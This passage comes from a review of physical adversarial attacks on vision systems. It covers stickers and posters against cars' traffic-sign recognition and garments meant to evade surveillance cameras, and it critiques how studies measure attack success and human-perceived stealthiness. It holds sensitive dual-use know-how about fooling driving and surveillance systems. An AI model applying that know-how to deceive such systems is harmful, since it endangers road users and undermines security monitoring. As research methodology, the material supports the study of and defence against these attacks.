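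Each combination had three runs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the ordinary signs every time. The attack failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in every run for the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. FTE, which had the best transfer rate in its original paper (89.8%), failed every time.

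The two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted frames on research models, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. They also had to reproduce the attacks because the original code was not public. Still, the gap is large, and it shows that success on research models does not reliably predict what a particular car will do.

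A possible explanation is the way the cars store signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

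This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work every time the car could register the sign. A false sign has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of m independent moments, the chances are:

hiding a sign throughout = pᵐ

making a false sign appear at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The table gives the results for ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
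|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

These figures are simplified. The moments are not really independent, since they share the same sticker, light and camera, and the chance of success changes as the car gets closer. If the attack always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, a 90% success rate per moment would give 90% in both columns. At that rate, real results for hiding probably lie between 35% and 90%.

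Wang, Xie and colleagues built a similar calculation from success rates measured at different distances. For SIB against the detector it was designed on, the rates in six five-metre stretches, from nearest to farthest, were 84.6%, 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2%, 100% and 100%. These rates average 87.1%, but multiplying them, as if the car had one chance to memorise the sign in each stretch, gives 39%. Leaving out the stretch between 5 and 10 metres, which had the lowest rate, would raise the product to 69%. The researchers averaged over several speeds and memorisation times and got 45.1%.

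How success is calculated can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Measured by frames, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its attack for creating a false stop sign. When the calculation included memory, the false-sign attack succeeded 87.6% of the time, almost twice as often as the hiding attack.

DiffSign's false signs appeared on the displays of two commercial vehicles 97% of the time when the cars drove past them, with the cars' memory cleared between runs. In a separate simulation, DiffSign made a car stop in all ten runs. Three earlier attacks never made it stop, although one of them had fooled detectors in 45.8% of digital tests. The DiffSign paper attributes the difference mainly to range, because the car recognised the DiffSign poster from much farther away and had time to react.

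Sign memory does not fully explain the commercial test results. The one model without it also resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were against a model with sign memory. The low speed may also have mattered. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so at the lower speed it has about five times as long to detect the sign. Hiding attacks might do better at normal speeds.

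### One patch from every side

Recent work proposes testing the same finished patch under many conditions. *AdvScene* reconstructs a real place in three dimensions from photographs, attaches a patch to an object in the reconstruction, and renders 2,457 views per scene, with gradual changes in distance, angle, camera direction and zoom. The result is an "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions in which the attack works. For attacks that hide an object or cause any wrong answer, *AdvScene* also subtracts the failures that happen without the patch.

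The researchers checked *AdvScene*'s predictions against photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes. They also tested the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it onto an image. For views from less than a metre away and at least 45 degrees to the side, the printed patches succeeded in 0.19% of photographs. *AdvScene* predicted a success rate of 0%, and the shortcut predicted 59.85%.

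Overall, *AdvScene* predicted a success rate of 45.96%, close to the measured 45.26%. Its predictions were less accurate at longer distances. For nearly head-on views from three metres or more, it predicted 42.17%, but the rate measured from photographs was 24.70%. The researchers therefore relied mainly on its results for near and medium distances.

In street scenes, the envelopes were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Two detectors also had different envelopes for the same patches. Such a map shows where an attack fails, which a single average cannot. *AdvScene* covers viewpoints more thoroughly than the commercial-car study, but it uses mostly static scenes and ordinary colour images, and it does not test braking, memory or a complete driving system.

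For surveillance systems, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* recommends that studies report four things:

- whether the effect persists over time, including whether the tracker keeps the right identity attached to the right person
- whether the attack works on both visible-light and thermal cameras, if the system uses both
- how the result changes with the camera and the distance
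- how realistic the carrier is, since a large printed board and a wearable garment imply different attacks

The review arranges tests in five stages: digital tests, physical tests in a laboratory, changes of distance and camera, persistence over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. It finds that most papers cover only the early stages. For example, a shirt might hide its wearer from a colour camera in 95% of frames, but that rate would not show whether a tracker could still follow the wearer between detections or whether a thermal camera could still record body heat.

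Studies are hard to compare even when their tests are realistic. A review of robot security, *SoK* (2026), finds no shared benchmark and no standard measures of effectiveness or stealthiness. It also finds too little evidence about how results change between simulation and reality.

### Effectiveness without an observer

None of these measures covers whether anyone would notice the object. More realistic tests include more of the machine and its surroundings, but they still do not include a person who looks at the attack.

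Researchers who study how machines respond to patches sometimes guess whether people would notice them. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe patches on stop signs as "very stealthy" but measure only detections, traffic violations and collisions. *REAP* says that even a ten-inch square patch would probably draw attention, but it does not test this either.

Even the surveillance review's fourth criterion, a realistic carrier, does not test stealthiness, since an adversarial coat may be easy to wear and still be conspicuous. DiffSign had to show its images to 121 people to find out how the images looked, because the 97% success rate on commercial cars did not measure appearance.

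## How stealthiness is measured

Researchers measure stealthiness either by calculating how much an altered image differs from the original or by showing it to people. A calculation is easy to run and always gives the same answer, but it only approximates what a person would notice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested 24 image measures on 20 digital attacks and found that none predicted people's responses accurately for every attack.

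### Distances between pixels

The ℓ∞ norm, often used as a perturbation budget, records only the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm combines all the changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ² )

Here δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the n values in the image. Neither norm takes account of how the changes are arranged.

Suppose a plain grey picture has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a value of 120. One change raises every pixel to 128. Another raises the left half to 128 and lowers the right half to 112. Both change every pixel's value by 8, so they have the same ℓ2 distance of √(10,000 × 8²) = 800 and the same ℓ∞ distance of 8. The first change makes the picture slightly lighter, which most people would miss without the original beside it, while the second creates a sharp edge down the middle.

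A barely visible change, such as shifting an image by one pixel, can also put the image at a large distance from the original. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured slightly shifted and rotated photographs of a dog and a horse, and found that at least one pixel value in each had changed by 87% or more of its range.

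The same researchers tested whether people see the same thing in two images separated by a small distance. They took 100 thumbnail photographs and made two altered versions of each, both at an ℓ2 distance of 6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to changing every value by about 28 on a scale of 0 to 255. People named the object correctly in 93% of the unaltered photographs, 89% of one altered set and 57% of the other. With an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. A small distance therefore does not rule out a change that people would see. Ordinary attacks at these distances may be less visible, though, because the researchers designed the lower-scoring altered set in each test to mislead people.

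### Structural similarity

SSIM, short for structural similarity, partly solves this problem by comparing small windows of the two images. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed it on the assumption that human vision is adapted to picking out structure. For each pair of windows, SSIM multiplies three scores:

luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

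structure = (σ₁₂ + c₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + c₃)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the two windows, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much the brightness varies. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when the windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. As *DSSIM* (2022) explains, the score is 1 only for identical images and cannot fall below −1.

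In the grey example, the uniformly lighter picture scores 0.998. The picture with an edge scores about 0.96 with windows eight pixels wide and the usual constants, so SSIM ranks the two correctly. A window centred on the edge scores about 0.48, but few windows include it, so the average stays high. A small, glaring sticker on a large sign could get a good SSIM score for the same reason.

Wang's slides on SSIM show five distorted versions of one picture. The versions have almost the same mean squared error (the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values), but their SSIM scores range from 0.671 to 0.989.

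SSIM also has failures. Sharif and his co-authors found a score of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. The rotated horse scored 0.36 against the original. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) adds that the original definition does not specify a colour space. If the software converts images to grey first, a red mark on a green background of the same brightness will not affect the score.

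### LPIPS

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it because networks trained to classify photographs turned out to respond to many of the differences that people notice. The software passes both images through such a network and reads off the features at several layers:

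LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of ( average over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y′ₗ) ‖² )

At each position, yₗ and y′ₗ are the lists of features for the two images, rescaled to the same length. The symbol ⊙ means each difference is multiplied by its own weight from the list wₗ. The researchers set the weights using people's judgements of which of two distorted images was closer to an original. A score of 0 means the network's features are the same for both images, and higher scores mean less similarity.

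Across six sets of such judgements, the network features agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time even before the researchers adjusted the weights, compared with 63.2% for ℓ2 distance and 63.1% for SSIM. The improvement is meaningful but modest, since guessing would score 50% and people agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time. The test images were 64 pixels square, too small to show whether a whole object looks odd in its surroundings.

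The ranking also depends on the test. *JLD* (2026) compares measures on pairs of distorted photographs that people had given clearly different ratings. None of the distortions was designed to fool a model. LPIPS matched people's judgments on 82.9% of the pairs, PSNR (a rescaled version of squared error) on 81.2%, and SSIM on 78.4%. DISTS, a newer measure that also uses a neural network, reached 93.0%.

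LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is open to adversarial examples itself. *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows image pairs that look different to people but that LPIPS scores as similar. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes people cannot see can reverse how a measure ranks two images by their similarity to a reference image. If an attack designer includes LPIPS in the objective, the resulting pattern may exploit the measure's flaws, so the designer should not also use LPIPS as proof that people will miss the pattern.

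### Objects without an original

All these measures need an original to compare with. For a stop sign with a faint sticker, the original is the clean sign, but a new poster or shirt has no obvious equivalent. A researcher could compare an adversarial shirt with a plain white one, but the score would mostly reflect that choice of shirt. An ordinary tartan shirt would also score as very different from plain white, and the white shirt would look suspicious if it were compared with tartan.

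Even if there is an original, the two photographs have to line up. If the camera moves slightly between them, the measured distance can be large even though the object hasn't changed. Researchers often avoid this problem by comparing the digital files, as in the tests of RFCoA, but those scores leave out how printing changed the pattern. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore judges naturalness from a single image, without a reference.

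Liu and colleagues tested how much it matters when people can't compare an altered image with its original. They collected 1,526 responses from computer science students in three experiments. One group saw each altered image beside its original and answered whether the two looked identical. Another group saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged whether each new image was benign or suspicious. The last group made the same judgement without any reference images.

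The researchers then compared the measures with the share of people who flagged each attack. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the attacks in the same order as people did and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Original beside it | Other clean images shown | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| ℓ2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
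| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Every measure matched people's judgments best when people could also see the original image. Without the original, LPIPS did better than the others, but even its scores were only a rough guide. For faint noise spread over a whole image, the correlations remained strong without the original, at 0.75 for LPIPS and 0.70 for SSIM. They were weak for patches and for changes such as colour filters, which have more in common with physical attacks.

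### Three questions to put to people

Studies with people mostly ask them to rate an object, pick out the altered one or name what they see.

A rating scale can capture degrees of oddness, but the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. An adversarial car that scores 2.8 out of 5 for naturalness may look much odder than a normal car or about average, depending on how people rate ordinary cars. Ratings also make it easy to show that a new attack looks more natural than an old one, even if both look very unnatural.

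Asking people to pick out the altered item has the advantage that their answers can be marked right or wrong. The detection rate for a perfect disguise depends on how the test is designed. If participants must choose one of two images, guessing gives 50%, so a 50% detection rate means they cannot tell the difference. If they can also answer "no difference", the rate for the same attack could be close to zero.

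These tests also need unaltered items, because a suspicious participant can catch every attack by flagging every item. Liu and colleagues' study had these results:

| What participants could compare with | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 |
| Other clean images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 |

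People given no clean images for reference flagged more of the altered images than people who were given some. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that people who don't know the data are less likely to notice attacks. But the group without reference images had a false alarm rate about 11 percentage points higher and a correct detection rate less than 6 points higher, so they were probably more suspicious rather than better at spotting attacks.

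In a naming test, people say what an image shows without being told of any alteration. Sharif and his co-authors used one in their study of norms, showing the original and altered images to separate groups so that nobody could compare them. One experiment used two sets of altered handwritten digits, each differing from the originals in fewer than 5% of pixels on average. People named 97% of the digits correctly when an algorithm had chosen the changes, but only 3% when a team member had edited them by hand to mislead both people and the model.

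Asking people to name an object is a good test of whether an attack has preserved the object's meaning, but a poor test of whether anybody would notice the attack. A driver can correctly name a stop sign covered in fluorescent stickers and still notice the stickers. The researchers acknowledge that a study of airport disguises, for example, would need to ask a different question.

Results also depend on who takes the test. Liu and colleagues tried to repeat the side-by-side test with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers gave up because the workers flagged about half of the pairs whether the images were identical or completely different. Zhang and colleagues had used the same marketplace for LPIPS and mixed in test questions with obvious answers. About 90% of their workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

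### Instructions, time and distance

People who are told that some images contain an attack will look for it. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge whether two image patches were the same, and first gave them practice pairs so that they would expect about 40% of pairs to be identical. Participants then called 36.4% of pairs the same. If they had expected nearly all the pairs to match, they might have missed more of the subtle differences.

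A small change in the wording of the question can also change the result. Li and colleagues asked 14 people which of ten pictures would look most natural attached to a car, and another 14 which picture looked most natural by itself. The first group preferred the cat, followed by the dog and Pikachu, while the second preferred the flower, followed by the bird and the cat. A designer who relied on the second question would have chosen the flower, which the first group considered less natural on a car than the cat.

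Viewing time varies widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues showed each patch for one second, with a quarter-second gap before the next, so participants had to compare patches from memory. Liu and colleagues set no time limit, and the median participant spent 91 seconds on 20 pairs, or about four and a half seconds per pair. The first test therefore measures stealthiness at a glance, and the second measures it under brief inspection.

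The size of a picture on the screen sets the distance from which participants seem to view the object. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide, seen from 10 metres, looks as wide as a 5.25-centimetre picture on a screen 70 centimetres away. If a researcher enlarges that picture to 20 centimetres, the sign looks as wide as it would from about 2.6 metres. Participants may notice details that a driver 10 metres away would miss, although a low-resolution photograph could hide details that the driver would see.

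What people compare the image with can matter more than any of these. One attack in Liu and colleagues' study applied an Instagram colour filter to the whole image. People noticed the change 98.6% of the time when they had the original beside it, but flagged the image only 33% to 39% of the time in the other two experiments. The filtered image was easy to distinguish from the original but looked like an ordinary photograph.

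### A benchmark for altered cars

Li and colleagues built Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN), the first large set of naturalness ratings for physical attacks. It contains 2,688 images of cars from the CARLA driving simulator. The cars are clean, decorated with a harmless painting, or covered with a pattern from one of five published attacks. Each version appears against two backgrounds, by day and by night, from three distances and many angles.

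The researchers recruited 126 people on a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each participant sat about 70 centimetres from a screen and looked at an image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their eyes. The image then disappeared, and they rated it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each person rated 320 images.

Clean simulated cars scored 3.93 on average, which is short of full marks, so that score is the baseline for judging the attacks. The most natural attack, MeshAdv, scored 2.77. Some of the attacks that scored lower, including AdvCam (Duan and colleagues' method for imitating a chosen style), came from papers that had presented them as more natural than earlier attacks.

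Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and changing the setting alone could raise an attack's score by up to 34.73%. The setting also affected how attacks ranked. People rated an attack called UPC as more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural from 10 metres and from some angles. A study that shows both attacks in the same single setting could therefore favour either one.

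People rated attacks as less natural when eye tracking showed that they looked more at the car or kept their gaze within a smaller area. Li and colleagues suggest that a pattern that draws attention elsewhere might look more natural. However, this is a correlation, and people may have stared because the car looked odd.

There are two reasons for caution about the ratings. First, participants had to judge whether each picture was "natural and beautiful", according to Li and colleagues' supplementary materials. This question mixes stealthiness with aesthetics, so an ugly but ordinary car could get a lower rating. Second, participants disagreed with one another. On a scale from about 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, their ratings scored 0.22, rising to 0.34 after the researchers removed the least consistent ones. Averaging at least ten ratings per image evens out much of this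 disagreement, but one person's reaction to an attack remains hard to predict.

### A model that predicts the ratings

Collecting ratings takes time and money, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. Their model, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), takes a single image, with no original to compare it with, and estimates how likely a person is to give each of the five ratings. Its predicted score is the average of the ratings, weighted by those likelihoods. For example, if it estimates a 50% chance each for ratings of 2 and 4, it predicts a score of 3.

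Besides making the model's scores more accurate, training brings its predicted likelihoods closer to the actual spread of ratings, so that it can distinguish an image everyone scores as 3 from one that divides people between 2 and 4. Training also makes the model rely more on the parts of the image that people looked at. Other models had often based their predictions on irrelevant background details.

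The table compares rank correlations with people's ratings. HyperIQA is an existing model for predicting image quality, which the researchers also trained on their data.

| Method | Simulated images | Attacks left out of training | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

On the simulated images, LPIPS had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the ratings. DPA was clearly better than either similarity measure on these images, but HyperIQA came close to DPA after training on the same ratings, so most of the gain came from the new data. DPA's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.55 on attacks left out of training, the ones researchers would most want to test, although it still did better than the other methods. None of the methods predicted the ratings well for the real photographs, which showed a toy car with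 printed patterns stuck to it.

Li and colleagues also added DPA's predictions to the objective of DAS, one of the five attacks, and asked 11 new participants to rate the results. The best version scored 18.93% higher for naturalness than the original attack and was 2.70% more effective. The improvement in naturalness is more convincing than a better DPA score would have been because the ratings came from people, but 11 people are a small sample.

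### Claims and tests in the literature

The supplement to the benchmark also lists published physical attacks and notes whether each paper claimed naturalness or stealthiness and how it tested the claim. The text reports that 7 of 22 papers from before 2020 made such a claim and gives the share as 21%, though it is 32%. For later papers it reports 13 of 26, or 50%, but the table has 27 rows for those years, which makes the share 48%. The share therefore rose, but by less than the printed percentages indicate.

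| Years | Attacks listed | Claimed to be natural or stealthy | Test listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 1 |
| 2020–2022 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 5 |

In five of the six tests, people identified the object, judged whether it looked natural, rated its naturalness from 1 to 10, or chose the most natural-looking of several patches. The sixth test used SSIM and a measure of colour difference. The results cannot show which attack looks most natural, because no two studies used quite the same test.

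The list marks the later eyeglass study as making no claim of naturalness, although that study tested whether people took the glasses for real ones. The main paper counts 11 papers with no experiment to support their claim of stealthiness, while the list leaves the test entry blank for 14. On either count, more than half of the papers that claimed stealthiness did not test it.

### Three "effectiveness properties"

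In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco and colleagues distinguish stealthiness to people from stealthiness to automatic detection, and test both separately from robustness to image compression. They call all three "effectiveness properties", but in this report only robustness to compression is part of effectiveness. A reader told that an attack has good "effectiveness properties" might think it reliably fools the model, when the phrase could equally mean that people fail to notice it.

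The attacks are entirely digital, and the researchers leave printed examples to future work. They altered photographs of cats so that a classifier would label them as dogs, using three existing methods and a new one called ECLIPSE. The results don't show whether a pattern would survive printing, distance or a change of light.

The compression test measured how much confidence the classifier lost in the label "dog" after the altered images were saved as JPEG files. The automatic detection test used a program trained to recognise attacks from the pattern of fine and coarse detail in an image. Its AUC score is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates altered images from clean ones perfectly. For human inspection, 127 people rated how altered each image looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

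| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 confidence after compression | Detector's AUC | Human ratings of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

SimBA-DCT was the hardest for people to notice, but it was easier for the detector to catch than SimBA, which people noticed much more often. These results support testing stealthiness to people and stealthiness to detectors separately.

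ECLIPSE appears to offer the best balance, but the columns cover different versions of the images. The researchers allowed each value to change by up to 10% of its range in the compression and detection tests, but only 5% in the survey. People might have noticed the stronger versions more often, and the weaker versions might have survived compression less well.

ECLIPSE's 89% in the first column is the share of images that lost less than 0.3 of their confidence after compression, although Panebianco and colleagues' conclusion describes it as adversarial success. The attack stops when the classifier's confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so an image that started at 0.51 and fell to 0.25 would count towards the 89% even if the classifier then gave another label. The share of images that lost less than 0.05 was 18.7% for ECLIPSE and 15.3% for Square Attack.

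The survey is another example of how a question can create suspicion. People who did not know what an adversarial example was gave higher alteration scores than people who did, even to the untouched images. Both groups ranked the attacks in the same order, so the comparison between attacks is more reliable than any single score.

### What a stealthiness claim has to name

Researchers can test a claim that an object is stealthy only if the claim specifies the observer, the task, the viewing conditions and the comparison object. Suppose 100 drivers pass an altered stop sign and another 100 pass an ordinary one at the same junction, all in daylight at 30 mph. A researcher then asks each driver to describe anything unusual about the junction. Four drivers in the first group mention the sign, as do three in the second.

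This result would support a claim about how the altered sign compares with an ordinary one for drivers who were not looking for an attack, at that speed and in that light. It would not apply to a road inspector who has a photograph of the original sign. Because the groups are small, even among drivers the altered sign could actually draw comments from about 6% more of them than the ordinary sign.

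A new shirt or poster is best compared with a range of ordinary ones, shown where people would normally see them.

Stealthiness also depends on the number of observers. If each passer-by has a 1% chance of noticing an altered sign, and their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 people will notice it. An attack that must work once in front of a single guard can therefore have a much higher detection rate per observer than one that must stay on a busy road for a week.

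## Ranking attacks by a single score

In the 2024 version of their survey, Wei, Tang and colleagues proposed a single score for comparing physical attacks that have different goals. They call it hiPAA, short for "hexagonal indicator of Physical Adversarial Attack", and use it to score more than 80 published attacks.

They argue for a common score partly because other people's experiments are hard to repeat. The objects can be expensive to make, printers and fabrics differ, and outdoor conditions change. Papers also pursue different goals, so each tends to report the measure that suits its own attack, and earlier benchmarks covered only one task and one aspect at a time. A score with several parts can also reveal qualities that an attack's designers neglected. For example, CPAttack gets 1.00 for effectiveness but only 0.17 for robustness.

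### The patch and AdvCam

The score is a weighted sum of six parts, each between 0 and 1:

hiPAA = 0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealthiness + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economy

Practicability is how easy the attack is to carry out, and a high economy score means the attack is cheap. The table shows the results for Brown and colleagues' conspicuous toaster patch and for AdvCam, a method by Duan and colleagues that disguises a pattern as something ordinary, such as stains.

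| Part | Weight | Adversarial patch | AdvCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Stealthiness | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Practicability | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Economy | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| hiPAA | | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| hiPAA with the weights of effectiveness and stealthiness exchanged | | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The two attacks are near opposites, yet their scores differ by only 0.02. Exchanging the weights of effectiveness and stealthiness puts AdvCam ahead. A much smaller change would be enough, since weights of 0.27 for effectiveness and 0.23 for stealthiness would give AdvCam a lead of 0.65 to 0.64.

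Wei, Tang and colleagues chose the weights by sorting the six parts into three tiers of importance. They acknowledge that one set of weights cannot suit every use, since effectiveness may matter most in a laboratory while stealthiness and cost may be critical in the real world. They suggest that future versions adapt the weights to the situation. That would make the score more useful for a particular threat model, but different users would then get different rankings and no longer share a common score.

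The scales also affect how much each criterion influences the total. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and can change the total by up to 0.30. Stealthiness is a rating from 1 to 5 divided by 5, so it cannot fall below 0.2 and can change the total by only 0.16. Effectiveness therefore has nearly twice the influence of stealthiness, although its weight is only one and a half times as large.

### Where the numbers come from

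Wei, Tang and colleagues calculate effectiveness from the results in each paper:

effectiveness = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy without the attack)

This part of the score divides the drop in accuracy by the accuracy before the attack, to adjust for how well each model originally worked. One early attack reduced a person detector's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.28, which gives 0.72. Another reduced the accuracy of a system that recognises the same person on different cameras from 87.9% to 27.1%, which gives 0.69. These figures cannot show whether the two systems were equally hard to fool. The researchers advise caution with this part of the score because the original papers used different datasets, test procedures and measures.

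A paper may also contain several results to choose from. Eykholt and colleagues designed a version of their road-sign stickers for detectors, and it succeeded 85.6% of the time indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Its effectiveness score is 0.85, apparently the indoor figure. Using the outdoor figure would reduce its hiPAA from 0.76 to 0.72.

Larger versions of Brown and colleagues' toaster patch fooled classifiers more often. Its scores of 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.24 for stealthiness therefore describe the same attack only if both refer to a patch of the same size.

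The robustness score is the fraction of these six conditions that a paper considers: other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. The patch gets four of the six and AdvCam three. The score does not depend on how well the attack performed. An attack tested under all six conditions could get 1.00 even if it worked in only 10% of photographs. An attack that worked in 95% of photographs from many angles and distances would get 0.33 if the paper considered no other conditions.

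Counting the conditions also takes judgment. A generous reader could credit AdvCam with five, all except other models, because Duan and colleagues either simulated them or varied them in their photographs. That would raise AdvCam's hiPAA to 0.70, and even one extra condition would put it ahead of the patch.

*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already found that small changes to a scene could make a large difference to an attack's performance. It called for either fuller reports or a different kind of score, one that accounts for scene changes and for how well the model performs without the attack. Such a score would describe the attack's behaviour, whereas the count in hiPAA mostly describes the study's design.

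The scores for stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability come from 30 adults, who rated every method after an introduction to physical adversarial attacks. The instruction for stealthiness was "Rate the stealthiness", on a scale from "very poor" to "very good". It did not specify an observer, distance or setting, and participants already knew from the introduction that they were looking at attacks.

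People can disagree widely about how stealthy projected-light attacks are. The 30 participants gave *SPAA* (2020), which has "stealthy" in its full name, a score of 0.23, slightly less than the toaster patch. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, class SPAA's stealthiness as high and that of OPAD, another projector attack, as only medium. But the participants rated OPAD stealthier than SPAA, at 0.28.

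SPAA also tested four settings that allowed increasingly visible changes. One classifier gave the intended label 41.54% of the time at the faintest setting and 76.92% at the strongest, while SSIM fell from 0.937 to 0.843. A single pair of scores, one for effectiveness and one for stealthiness, cannot represent all four settings.

Duan and colleagues tested the patch and AdvCam digitally on the same 150 photographs and the same model, which provides the most direct check on the inputs for the two attacks. AdvCam produced the intended label for 122 photographs (81%) and the patch for 101 (67%). If these rates replaced the effectiveness scores of 0.40 and 1.00, AdvCam would have a hiPAA of 0.76 and the patch 0.56.

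This test is biased too, in AdvCam's favor. Duan and colleagues were testing their own method, and they confined the patch to a circle inside the area that AdvCam could alter. They also made a separate attack for each photograph, whereas Brown and colleagues had designed their patch to work in any scene. Still, the test shows that AdvCam's low effectiveness score depends partly on how it is tested.

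### Holding one goal fixed

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by holding one goal at a stated level and comparing attacks on the other. *VIPA* does this with projected patterns. The researchers projected each attack onto five scenes, photographed every scene from 20 new viewpoints, and gave the photographs to three classifiers. At an average colour difference of 1.58, on a scale designed to match human perception, VIPA caused an error in 71.33% of cases and SPAA in 57.67%.

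This result is much clearer than a difference in hiPAA because it applies to a stated colour difference and a known set of viewpoints. However, SPAA is designed for a single fixed viewpoint, so the test provides little evidence about which attack would do better against a stationary camera.

The level has to be measured from the finished images, because the same design setting can produce different results. When both attacks used a higher threshold for the size of the change, SPAA's colour difference rose to 1.94, while VIPA's stayed at 1.59. Patches of the same size can also differ in visibility, so *DynamicPAE* (2024) reports stealthiness measures alongside its attack results to make the comparison fairer.

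Researchers can also hold effectiveness constant and compare stealthiness. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage to traffic signs, increases the damage until the attack succeeds about 98% of the time, then uses SSIM as a stand-in for realism. It leaves out AdvCam because AdvCam needs a style picture for each attack, and there is no clear rule for choosing one. The choice matters because a bad one could make AdvCam look far less natural than it needs to.

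A stated minimum for naturalness means more if people helped to set it. *MVPatch* (2023) used feedback from 20 participants to set a minimum naturalness score of 75. People generally found patches above that score more natural. Giving naturalness more weight raised the score from 35.59 to 81.01 but made the patches less effective, and the minimum of 75 marks the trade-off the researchers chose.

Setting a minimum score for either goal is a quick way to choose between the toaster patch and AdvCam. Only AdvCam qualifies if the minimum is a stealthiness of 0.8, equivalent to "good" on the rating scale, despite its low effectiveness score. With a minimum effectiveness of 0.8 instead, only the patch qualifies.

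A proper comparison would need versions of the attacks that look equally natural, such as a patch redesigned to look as natural as AdvCam. Brown and colleagues moved toward this with their tie-dye patch, but they did not ask people to rate it.

Duan and colleagues' digital test came close to holding effectiveness fixed, because they showed 130 people only images that had fooled the model. The participants judged AdvCam's images "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time and the patch's 19.0% of the time. Since all the images were successful attacks, AdvCam's advantage did not come from making weaker ones. However, the patches were not disguised, and the researchers had increased AdvCam's strength only until each attack succeeded, which helped keep its images natural.

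### Plotting both goals

Plotting each attack as a point, with effectiveness on one axis and stealthiness on the other, avoids the need for weights or a fixed level. An attack dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The attacks that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses the same idea to design digital attacks, searching for the best combinations of strength and low visibility. It contrasts this approach with maximising strength within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

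Whether one attack dominates another on the plot depends on the measurements used. With hiPAA's inputs, the patch scores 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.24 for stealthiness, while AdvCam scores 0.40 and 0.88, so neither dominates. In Duan and colleagues' digital results, the patch scores 67% and 19.0%, while AdvCam scores 81% and 80.7%, so AdvCam dominates.

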